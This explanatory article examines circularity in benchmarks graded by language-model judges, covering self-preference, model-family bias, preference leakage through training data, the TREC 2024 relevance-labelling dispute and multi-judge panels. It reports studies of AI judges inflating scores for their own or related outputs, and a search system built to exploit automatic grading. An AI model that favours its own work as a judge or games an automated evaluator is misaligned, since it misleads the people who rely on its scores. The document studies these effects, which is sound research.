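# Circularity in benchmarks judged by language models, and what rule-based signals such as hedge-word counts can add

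## How model-judged benchmarks work and where circularity enters

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence systems. A program can score multiple-choice answers by checking them against a key, but open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel blog post, have no key. Since 2023, many benchmarks have graded answers to open-ended tasks by prompting a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

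The judge is often the same kind of system as the ones it grades, and sometimes the same model. A benchmark is circular when the judge and the systems it grades share a model, lineage, training signal or errors in a way that lets scores rise without a gain in quality. One response is to add measurements that don't use a language model, such as a program that counts hedge words.

### How an LLM judge scores an answer

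*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. It also introduced three formats for judging answers with a language model. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer out of ten. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to the judge's prompt. Pairwise comparison is hard to scale because the number of pairs grows from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. Single-answer grading avoids this problem, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

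Details of the prompt strongly affect a judge's verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, so they counted a win only if an answer won both times. On maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had written itself. The judge of Arena-Hard, a later benchmark of difficult user requests, also writes its own reference answer first. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, this judge scored 56.57 overall on *JudgeBench* (2024), which tests judges on pairs of answers labelled for correctness. A self-written reference helps when the judge can solve the problem, but when it can't, the judge compares answers against its own mistake.

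Benchmark designers adopted model judges because human grading was slow and costly, and Zheng and colleagues considered it "extremely challenging" to write a rule-based program to grade open-ended answers. They also found encouraging agreement between GPT-4 and 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers on 85% of votes, while the labellers agreed with one another on 81%. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

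### Quality, bias and noise

A simple model of the judge's score makes circularity measurable:

judge's score = quality + bias + noise

Quality is whatever the designers of the benchmark want to measure. Noise varies at random and averages out over many answers. Bias comes back whenever the same kind of answer comes back, so more data does not remove it. A bias that falls equally on every system is harmless to a ranking: a judge that adds half a point to everyone leaves the order as it was. The damage comes from unequal bias, hence the definition:

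inflation = average bias toward the favoured systems − average bias toward the others

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) includes a human check in which three people scored a sample that an LLM judge had also scored, without knowing which model wrote each text. The judge gave outputs from the GPT family 3.85 on average, and the people gave them 3.52. For the Claude family, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. If the human average stands for quality, the judge's average bias is 0.33 for GPT outputs and 0.16 for Claude outputs, a difference of 0.17 in favour of GPT. The cause could be kinship between the judge and the GPT models, a style the judge scores highly, or chance in a small sample.

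*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version, a regression fitted to scores from nine models acting as both writers and judges on 596 prompts. The regression splits the bias into a judge's general leniency, a bonus for its own answers and a bonus for answers from its own model family. It also allows the slope between quality and score to differ between judges. In the paper's illustration, a judge gives an answer that humans rated 0.5 a score of 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it, a bonus of 0.25.

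The method needs human ratings to separate self-bias from real differences in quality. Without them, a judge can give its own answers a large bonus without detection if those answers are worse than its rivals', because the bonus only makes up the difference. A judge that writes better answers can look biased even though its higher scores are partly deserved. The method's main weakness is that it assumes judges and people otherwise have the same preferences. If a judge favors long answers more than people do, the regression can count that preference as self-bias or fail to detect self-bias that exists.

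### Four routes to circularity

A judge can favor some systems over others because it grades its own answers or those of related models, because developers used its signal to build or train the systems it grades, or because nobody checked it against anything except labels made by models.

Circularity is plainest when a model grades its own answers. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues argue in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) that an LLM judge tends to rate text as good if it would probably have produced that text itself. Zheng and colleagues had already suspected that judges show self-preference, favouring their own answers more than quality warrants, but thought their data too limited to settle the question.

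Replacing the judge with another model from the same family only partly solves the problem. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges gave other members of their own family higher scores than the human ratings justified, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects look small, but they could decide which model came first, because most scores in that study lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as large as the measured self-bias.

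A benchmark's baseline answers can also come from a model related to the judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard as using a GPT-4 judge to compare every system's answer with a baseline answer from a different version of GPT-4. If the judge favored GPT-4's style, systems that write differently would win less often against the baseline, while systems that write like GPT-4 would avoid this disadvantage.

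A judge can also favor models trained on its own outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned small student models on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students in pairs. The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its mean win rate under both teachers, as a percentage of that mean, averaged over the two students in a pair. For example, a student that wins 60% of its comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other has a mean of 50%, so its excess is 20%. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%.

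The score fell as the judge and data source became less closely related. It stayed near 20% when the source model had learned from the judge's output, but dropped to 8.9% when the judge came from the same series as the source and to 2.8% when it came from an older series of the same family. The score was only 5.2% for students that learned from a teacher's preferences between answers rather than by imitating its answers. The effect was absent for the pairing of GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, where the score was −0.1%.

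When asked to pick out their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing, yet a small trained text classifier told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. Style evidently carries a trace of the teacher. All these scores compare judges with each other and use no human labels, so they show a split by model lineage but not which judge is closer to human judgment.

A developer can also build the judge into the product. Dietz and colleagues compare this to a test of BM25, an old search formula that ranks documents by matching words. If the ten documents that BM25 ranks highest defined what counts as relevant, BM25 would get a perfect score, and nobody would accept the test. A search system that orders its results with an LLM judge and is then graded by the same judge has much the same problem.

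The last way circularity can enter is through the check on the judge, when the reference labels come from another model. Those labels, like the judge's scores, combine quality, bias and noise. Subtracting them from the judge's scores cancels quality, as it should, but also cancels any bias the two models share, so the check misses that bias. For this reason, Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that substituting model scores for human ones in their regression "would introduce circularity". They tried model-made references only after separating the data by model family, and then obtained similar estimates of bias.

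A model judge can score higher when it is compared with a model-made reference than with human votes. On MT-Bench, with ties excluded, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched its own single-answer grades 97% of the time and human votes 85% of the time. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with Claude 95% of the time and with people 87% of the time. Counting ties narrows the gap to 70% against 66% on MT-Bench and 66% against 64% on the Arena votes, so the difference is mostly in the clear-cut cases. High agreement between models does not establish a shared bias, because the agreement rate alone cannot show why they agree. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that models may agree because they reason independently and well, because they saw the same benchmark items in training, or because they inherited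 the same habits.

Adding human review helps only if the person judges before seeing the model's verdict, because labels that people merely approve can end up being the model's own. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's verdict to labellers who had disagreed with it. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. But Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people conform to a model's assessment even when it is demonstrably wrong, so the 34% may partly reflect conformity.

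### Signals from fixed rules

A programmatic signal is a measurement made with fixed rules and no language model at scoring time. One example is a unit test, which runs code on a known input and checks the result, such as whether a sorting function given 3, 1, 2 returns 1, 2, 3. Another is a length count, and a third is a regular expression, or regex, which is a pattern for finding matching strings in text. The regex `\b(perhaps|possibly|might)\b` matches any of three hedges, which are words that signal doubt. In "The treaty perhaps dates from 1648, though it might be later", it matches two of the eleven words, or about 18 per 100 words.

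Simple rules can be informative when they suit the task. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared thirteen LLM judges on answers from nine models. Only the largest and best judges aligned reasonably well with people, but a string-matching rule called "contains" still ranked the nine models reasonably well.

A regex generates no answers and belongs to no model family, so its counts are free of self-preference and bias toward related models. Training can still introduce circularity, because a developer who rewards a model for hedging will raise its hedge count whether or not the answers improve.

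### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same score, whether or not that score is correct. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality its users care about. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, write that random error (noise in the model above) harms reliability and systematic error (bias) harms validity.

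A regex that counts hedge words returns the same number for the same text every time, but it also counts "might" in "the might of the Roman army" as a hedge. Even a perfect count of hedges would give "The capital is perhaps Canberra" and "The capital is perhaps Sydney" the same score. Whether the count is valid depends on its use, since it may measure wording well but accuracy badly.

An LLM judge can be highly reliable but have poor validity. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, whatever the answers' quality. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. It also had the worst position bias, 0.192 on a scale from 0 (answer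 order makes no difference) to 0.5 (the same position always wins). Gemini 2.5 Pro's position bias was 0.002.

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have tested the reliability of LLM judges much more thoroughly than their validity. The usual evidence of validity is correlation with human labels, which is only as good as the labels. In SummEval, a standard set of human-rated summaries, people saw five summaries together and rated the fluency of each on a five-point scale. Later studies used these ratings to validate judges, but asked the judges for scores out of 3, 10 or 100, and some supplied their own definition of fluency or none. These differences make the correlations hard to interpret. Human labels still help guard against circularity because they are produced independently of the judge.

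### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can also mislead because two graders will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge and a person each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 88. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass an answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. They both pass 84 answers, both fail 4 and differ on 12, so the judge caught four of the ten answers that the person failed. A judge that passed everything would agree with the person on 90 answers, two more than this judge, but its kappa would be 0.

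On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found raw agreement with human labels between 0.79 and 0.85 across the 21 judges, and kappa between 0.38 and 0.51. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by an average of 38.6 percentage points. The difference was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, a set of pairs with one preferred answer each.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap on MT-Bench between a judge's raw agreement of 0.85 and its kappa of 0.48 to chance correction, with chance agreement near one third because a verdict can be A, B or tie. But raw agreement of 0.85 with chance at one third gives a kappa of 0.78. Their raw figure excludes items that people called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them. Zheng and colleagues report 66% agreement with ties included, which gives a kappa of 0.49 by the same formula, close to the reported 0.48. Much of the gap therefore probably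 reflects poor agreement between judges and people on ties. The advice to report kappa beside raw agreement still holds, as long as both cover the same items.

The judges' ranks also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A judge that matches people's preferences may be poor at spotting the correct answer. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning for these runs, so the same models might do better with it on.

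Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly all the labels are alike. In the human ratings that Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected, all three raters agreed 81% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a related chance-corrected measure, averaged only 0.28. Kappa also cannot detect circularity. With chance agreement at 50%, GPT-4's 97% agreement with itself across two formats gives a kappa of 0.94, while its 85% agreement with people gives 0.70.

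## Models that grade their own answers

A judge may favour its own answers because it recognises them or because they are better. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested the first explanation on news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They took 1,000 articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarised every article, then acted as judges.

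The researchers measured self-preference by showing a judge two summaries of an article, one its own and one from another model or a person, and asking which was better. They measured self-recognition by showing it the same kind of pair and asking which one it had written. They scored each pair from 0 to 1 using the probability the judge gave to each option, then averaged the scores from both orders of the summaries. The averaging mattered because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

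GPT-4 picked its own summary out of a pair with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from human ones but not from those of other models. When GPT-4 was shown a single summary and asked whether it had written it, it rarely answered yes, even when it had.

Self-preference was detectable without human ratings, by adding together how often each of two models preferred its own summaries to the other's. If both judges applied the same standard of quality, the two figures would add up to 100%. If GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's in 70% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 preferred its own in 55% of the same pairs, the total would be 125%. In the experiment, the total was more than 100% for every two judges. The total doesn't show which judge is responsible for the excess, and each model may just write the kind of summary it rates highly.

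### Does recognition cause preference?

Panickssery and colleagues then changed the judges' self-recognition to see whether self-preference would change too. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries of 500 articles, labeled to show which summary the model had written. The models' accuracy at recognizing their own summaries rose above 90% on the other 500 articles. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference increased linearly with self-recognition, even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

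The researchers checked two other explanations. If training had improved the models' summaries, a stronger preference for them would be justified, but the judges' average preference for the new summaries over the old was only 0.46. Training might also have changed the judges in some way unrelated to authorship, so the researchers trained control versions on length, vowel count and readability, and others to answer "1" every time or at random. These versions fell on the same line.

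The line shows that the two scores are correlated, but not that recognition causes preference. Panickssery and colleagues say that proving causation would require tools for inspecting a model's internal workings that did not yet exist. Both scores are also confidence levels, taken from similar prompts about the same pairs. Fine-tuning made the models more confident in general, which could have made both scores more extreme. The results from the control versions are consistent with this explanation, since their training had nothing to do with authorship.

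A test with labels gave more direct evidence, but only for some models and datasets. When the researchers named the source of each summary but swapped the names, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference on XSUM to the summary that carried their own name. The swap had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2. A judge in a benchmark normally sees no names, so it would have to recognise its own writing to show this kind of favouritism.

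### Warranted and harmful self-preference

The main objection to all such measurements is that a model that writes better answers should choose its own more often. Suppose a model's answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and the model chooses its own in 66. Compared with an even split, it seems to favour itself by 16 points, but 10 of those reflect better answers, so the inflation is 6 points.

A net figure of 6 can hide larger errors. The judge might have chosen itself in 54 of the 60 pairs it deserved to win and in 12 of the 40 it deserved to lose. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express this as a difference between unearned credit and unrecognised merit:

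inflation = (share of pairs it should lose × rate of choosing itself there) − (share it should win × rate of choosing the rival there)

In the example, this is (0.4 × 0.30) − (0.6 × 0.10), or 0.06. The 30% is the harmful part, and a judge can mask it by marking down too many of its own good answers.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to determine when a model's answer deserved to win. The tasks were 500 maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions of fact (MMLU) and programming tasks checked by running the code (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. They judged each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

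Models that solved more problems also judged answers more accurately, with a correlation between the two accuracies of 0.80 on maths, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 on code. They also chose their own answers more often, and were usually right to. In maths pairs where exactly one answer was right, when the largest Qwen model chose its own answer, it was correct about 97% of the time. But when only the other model's answer was right, the same Qwen model still chose its own in 86% of maths pairs and 73% of factual pairs.

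These two results are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. If a judge is right in 95 of 100 such pairs and always picks itself, 95% of its choices are warranted, even though it also picks itself in all five pairs where it is wrong. A high share of warranted choices is therefore weak evidence of fair judging. The damage to a ranking depends on both how often the judge is wrong and how often it picks itself when it is. This judge inflates its own score by only 5 points because it was wrong in only five pairs.

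### Comparing one wrong answer with another

Even the harmful rate may overstate self-preference, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, no matter who wrote the wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues compare such a judge to a student who can't answer an open-ended exam question and has to guess when the same question is multiple choice.

Their control replaces the judge's own answer with a proxy, which is a losing answer from another model. For each question on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's, they looked for other models whose answers also lost to that rival. They then had the judge compare each proxy with the same rival answer to the same question, and averaged the results if there were several proxies.

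surplus = probability of choosing its own losing answer − probability of choosing a proxy

In the earlier example, the judge chose its own answer in 30% of the pairs it should have lost. If it would also choose a proxy's answer in 25% of those pairs, only 5 percentage points are due to a preference for its own answers.

Each question gives both probabilities, so a paired t-test can check whether the average surplus is more than chance:

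t = average surplus / (standard deviation of the surplus / √number of questions)

Pairing compares each hard question with itself. With an average surplus of 5 points and a standard deviation of 30, 400 questions give a t of 3.3, which is strong evidence. With 40 questions, t is about 1.1, which chance could easily produce.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, including those of Panickssery and Chen, with 16 models, 9 datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the experiments still showed statistically significant self-preference after the control.

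The 10.4% is an average over very different judges. Some favoured other models' wrong answers over their own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets large surpluses elsewhere. The MMLU results show this variation as average probabilities in per cent. The middle column is the first minus the last.

| Judge | Own wrong answer | Proxy's wrong answer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9 | 51.1 | 2.8 |
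| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8 | 42.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0 | 47.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6 | 50.5 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8 | 39.5 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9 | 39.8 | −5.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2 | 42.3 | 0.9 |

Larger models in each family had a larger surplus, so the trend that Chen and colleagues found still holds. For Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, about a third of the original figure remains. Those two results are based on only 50 and 58 questions, because the strongest models made few mistakes.

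A surplus could also arise because the judge and the proxy gave different answers. A judge that answered C to a multiple-choice question probably rates C as correct, so if the proxy answered D, the judge would choose its own answer for its content. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only proxies with the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed. Averaged over maths, facts and code, the surplus was 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B. These are three of the strongest judges, and they seem to favour something in their own wording. For the other eight judges, the surplus was zero or negative.

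The surplus was negative on news summaries, the material used in the original experiment. GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries an average probability of 49% on CNN/DailyMail and 47% on XSUM, 18 and 23 points less than it gave the proxies. But this test may also be circular, because GPT-5 decided which summary in each pair was better. If GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's style, a GPT-4 summary would lose only when it was clearly worse, while a summary by Llama or DeepSeek could lose when it was nearly as good. GPT-4 would then favour the proxies even with no bias of its own, and any self-preference would be harder to detect.

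For open-ended questions and translation, three other models voted on which answer was better. The surplus was 3 to 8 points on translation and 9 to 12 on truthfulness. Roytburg and colleagues recommend using human labels in future work.

Chen and colleagues reported that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before the verdict, but this effect was inconsistent when proxies were used as a control. On MMLU, reasoning lowered the surplus for all five judges tested, and for Llama 3.3 70B it fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points. On maths, the surplus rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5 7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5 14B. The comparison is rough because the runs with and without reasoning covered very different numbers of questions.

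### Bias towards a model family

If judges also favoured models from their own family, using those models as proxies would make the surplus look too small. Roytburg and colleagues got nearly the same results without those proxies, so family bias probably matters little for the judges they tested.

The human check in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* gives a weak hint that a stronger model also favors its own family. It compared GPT-5's scores with human ratings on 54 submissions for each of three tasks. Participants had produced the submissions with help from GPT or Claude models. The human raters scored the GPT submissions 0.12 points higher than the Claude submissions, and GPT-5 scored them 0.29 points higher.

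The extra 0.17 points were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The design may also have diluted any family effect, because people shaped the submissions and DALL-E 3 drew the pictures for both families. The human scores were an unreliable standard too, since the raters' scores correlated with each other at only 0.30, about as weakly as GPT-5's did with theirs. Still, if the offset in the human check were real, it would be large enough to account for the GPT family's 0.15-point lead in GPT-5's scores across all the study's submissions.

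### Judges from several families

The usual remedy is a panel of judges from different model families, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* proposed. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) studied a panel of five models that graded one another and themselves. The researchers used MT-Bench, with ten answers to each question, and MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions. The average MT-Bench scores, out of ten, were as follows, with one column for each judge.

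| Answers by | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen tied for first when it was the judge and came last under every other judge. The comparison between Gemini and GPT-5.2 shows why a model's rating of itself should be checked against ratings from other models. Both rated themselves higher. The three outside judges rated Gemini higher by 0.16 points on average, and Gemini rated itself higher by 0.17, which is close to their result. GPT-5.2 rated itself higher by 0.47, even though the outside judges favored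 Gemini on average.

GPT-5.2 didn't do this on MindEval, which uses a five-point scale, where it scored Claude 0.29 points above itself. Claude gave itself a lead of 1.45 points over GPT-5.2, while the other three judges put that lead at 0.25 on average. Four of the five judges ranked Claude first, so its rank seems deserved, but its own estimate of its lead seems too large.

To see how much the choice of judge matters, Zhu and colleagues split the variance of a model's benchmark score into parts. For n questions, m answers to each question, and K judges drawn at random from a panel of P:

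variance = question variance / n + answer variance / (n × m) + residual variance / (n × m × K) + (judge variance / K) × (P − K) / (P − 1)

The first three terms shrink as the benchmark grows, but the last depends only on the judges and reaches zero when the whole panel takes part. For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, with one judge and one answer to each of the 80 questions, the first three terms add up to about 0.016 and the last is 0.339, so doubling the number of questions would remove only about 2% of the variance.

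Much of the variance between judges is general leniency or strictness, which leaves a ranking unchanged, so a better test is how often the leading model changes. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly sampled five judge calls per question from their MT-Bench data and checked whether the winner matched the full panel's. With one judge for the whole benchmark, the winner differed in 51% of samples. Drawing a judge at random for each answer reduced this to 33%, and having all five judges score a single answer per question reduced it to 27%.

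The paper's own method, CyclicJudge, did best, with a different winner in 20% of samples. It assigns the judges in rotation, so that the first answer goes to one judge and the second to the next. Each judge scores equally often, which cancels the differences in their average strictness, and the five calls cover five different answers instead of one. With 50 calls per question, the winner differed in only 0.2% of samples, while a single judge still gave a different winner about half the time. On MindEval, a single judge changed the winner in 20% of samples, while all three ways of using several judges kept it the same every time.

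These percentages measure agreement with the panel's own average, which can be biased. Gemini leads GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench by 0.03 points when all five judges are averaged, but by 0.16 points when the average includes only the three judges that wrote neither answer. The score GPT-5.2 gave itself accounts for most of the difference between those leads. Averaging over a panel divides the effect of each judge's self-preference by the number of judges but does not remove it. CyclicJudge closely reproduces the panel's average, so its scores include the same self-preference.

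Comparing two models only through judges that wrote neither answer would remove direct self-preference, but not a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for the same style. In the variance model, a shared bias becomes part of the evaluated model's average score and adds nothing to the judge variance, so the judges can agree closely and still be wrong.

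## Leaderboards whose systems contain the judge

Self-preference is easy to look for when the judge's own answers are on the leaderboard, but harder to notice when developers have built the judge, or a similar model, into the systems it grades. Search is a well-studied case because judging results is nearly the same task as finding them. Both involve estimating how relevant a document is to a query.

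A search system usually works in stages. A fast keyword method such as BM25 picks perhaps a thousand documents from a collection of millions, and a slower model called a reranker puts them in a better order. To compare systems, researchers need relevance labels, grades for how well each document answers a query. Human assessors have traditionally produced these labels at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run for over thirty years. LLM judges can now produce them much more cheaply.

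### How a validated judge stops being valid

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, the computer scientist Laura Dietz describes how a judge that once worked well can become invalid. Researchers compare the judge with human assessors on existing systems and accept it because the two agree. Developers then find that the same kind of judge improves their own systems, and use it to rerank documents, filter training data or label new training examples. The leaderboard fills with systems that contain some version of the judge, and nobody has validated the judge on such systems. Its scores now depend partly on how closely a system matches the judge, so a worse system can win. Dietz calls this a co-adaptation spiral, and it can happen without any intent to cheat.

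Her example of the circularity is the BM25 test mentioned earlier, with relevance defined as appearing in BM25's own top 20 results. Suppose people would call 8 of those 20 documents relevant. A rival's top 20 includes 14 documents that people would call relevant, but only 9 of its 20 are also on BM25's list. The rival would win 14 to 8 on human judgments but lose 20 to 9 on BM25's labels. An LLM judge is much better than BM25 at recognising relevance, so the distortion should be smaller.

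### The dispute over TREC 2024

The main evidence that labels from language models can replace human ones comes from TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and uses them to write an answer. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) analysed 77 entries from 19 teams to the search part of the track. For 27 queries, human assessors graded passages from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (perfectly relevant). UMBRELA, a tool that prompts GPT-4o, graded the same passages.

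Each set of grades gave every system a score called nDCG, which is higher when the best passages appear near the top. In its simplest form:

nDCG = (sum of grade / log₂(position + 1)) / (the same sum for the best possible order)

Kendall's tau then measured how well the two resulting rankings of the systems agreed:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

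For nDCG over the first 20 results, tau was 0.89, so only 5 or 6 of every 100 pairs of systems were ordered differently under the two sets of labels. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors when the aim is to rank systems. They also had assessors edit UMBRELA's labels for other queries, but saw no clear benefit to justify the cost.

Human labels contain mistakes too. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", UMBRELA had rejected a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, but an assessor gave it the top grade. The study had only one assessor per query, so it's unclear how well two people would have agreed.

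Agreement between UMBRELA and the assessors was much weaker on single queries, where tau averaged 0.55. Averaging over queries cancels this noise, so a judge with unreliable labels can still rank systems well. But only a few of the 2024 entries used methods from LLM judges, so a bias towards such systems would have been hard to detect.

Clarke and Dietz (2024) rejected the conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Clarke's team had entered two systems that used LLM judges. The team designed one to exploit automatic grading. It pooled documents from 15 searches, sorted them by GPT-4o's verdicts, and came 5th under UMBRELA but 28th under human assessors. The other reranked the track's baseline results with an LLM judge, which moved them from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA and from 9th to 4th under human assessors.

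### Reranking every system with the judge

Clarke and Dietz then simulated a competition in which every team used UMBRELA as its final reranker. This can distort scores. Suppose a system ranks passage A above passage B. People grade A 3 and B 1, while UMBRELA grades A 1 and B 3. The original order has an nDCG of 1 under the human grades and 0.80 under UMBRELA's. Reranking by UMBRELA's grades puts B first, which raises the nDCG under UMBRELA's grades to 1 and lowers it under the human grades to 0.80.

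In the real data, UMBRELA was right often enough that reranking consistently improved the systems' scores under human labels. Dietz accepts that building a judge into a system can improve its quality as people rate it. But after the reranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA and between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels. The UMBRELA and human rankings also agreed less than before, as these values of tau show. "Top" means best according to human labels.

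| Systems compared | Original entries | After reranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five systems, tau after reranking was −0.40, but that figure is based on only ten pairs, seven of which were in opposite orders. Among the top 20, most of the disagreement predated the reranking, so circularity added only a little.

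The larger drop among the top 60 may also be due to similarity between the systems, since reranking everything with one tool probably makes them more alike. Any two sets of labels, including those of two people, will disagree more often about systems that are nearly equal. With only 27 queries and no second assessor, it's hard to say how much of the drop is due to circularity.

Even so, agreement on past systems doesn't guarantee that the judge will rank new ones correctly. A high tau means that the judge's biases were small compared with the differences between the systems it graded. If three systems deserve 40, 50 and 60 points and the judge adds between 0 and 3 points to each, it will rank them correctly. But if two new systems deserve 60 and 62, and the weaker one gains 5 extra points because it contains a copy of the judge, the same judge will rank them wrongly.

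Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) found in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* that judges can do well in validation and still favour themselves. The researchers turned eight rerankers from three model families into judges, for example by labelling a document relevant if the reranker's score passed a threshold. On TREC data from 2019 to 2023, these judges matched or beat UMBRELA at reproducing human rankings of past systems in about half of the comparisons.

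Each judge then graded BM25 alone and BM25 followed by each of the eight rerankers. The judges tended to rate their own reranker highest, followed by others from its family. A judge's own reranker comes first almost automatically, as in the BM25 example, because it puts the documents it scores highest at the top. The high ratings for others in its family are more informative, since their scores come from different models. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) also reports that LLM judges significantly favour LLM-based rerankers and struggle to detect small differences between systems.

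### Training data from a relative of the judge

A developer can also bring the judge's preferences into a system through training data, without running the judge. Li and colleagues measured this preference leakage for three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training data. The two may be the same model. One may inherit from the other, which means that a developer made it by fine-tuning the other or by training on the other's answers. Or the two may only share a family, with a similar architecture and overlapping training data, and leakage was weakest in this case.

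Most developers mix data from several sources, so Li and colleagues also diluted the training set with human-written text or answers from other models. Leakage grew with the share of data from the judge's model, and they found no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

Part of the effect comes from style. Li and colleagues had a separate model rewrite the students' answers to remove stylistic features while keeping the content, then had the answers judged again. The leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for students of GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for students of Llama and Gemini. The remaining leakage could come from content or from traces of style that the rewriting missed.

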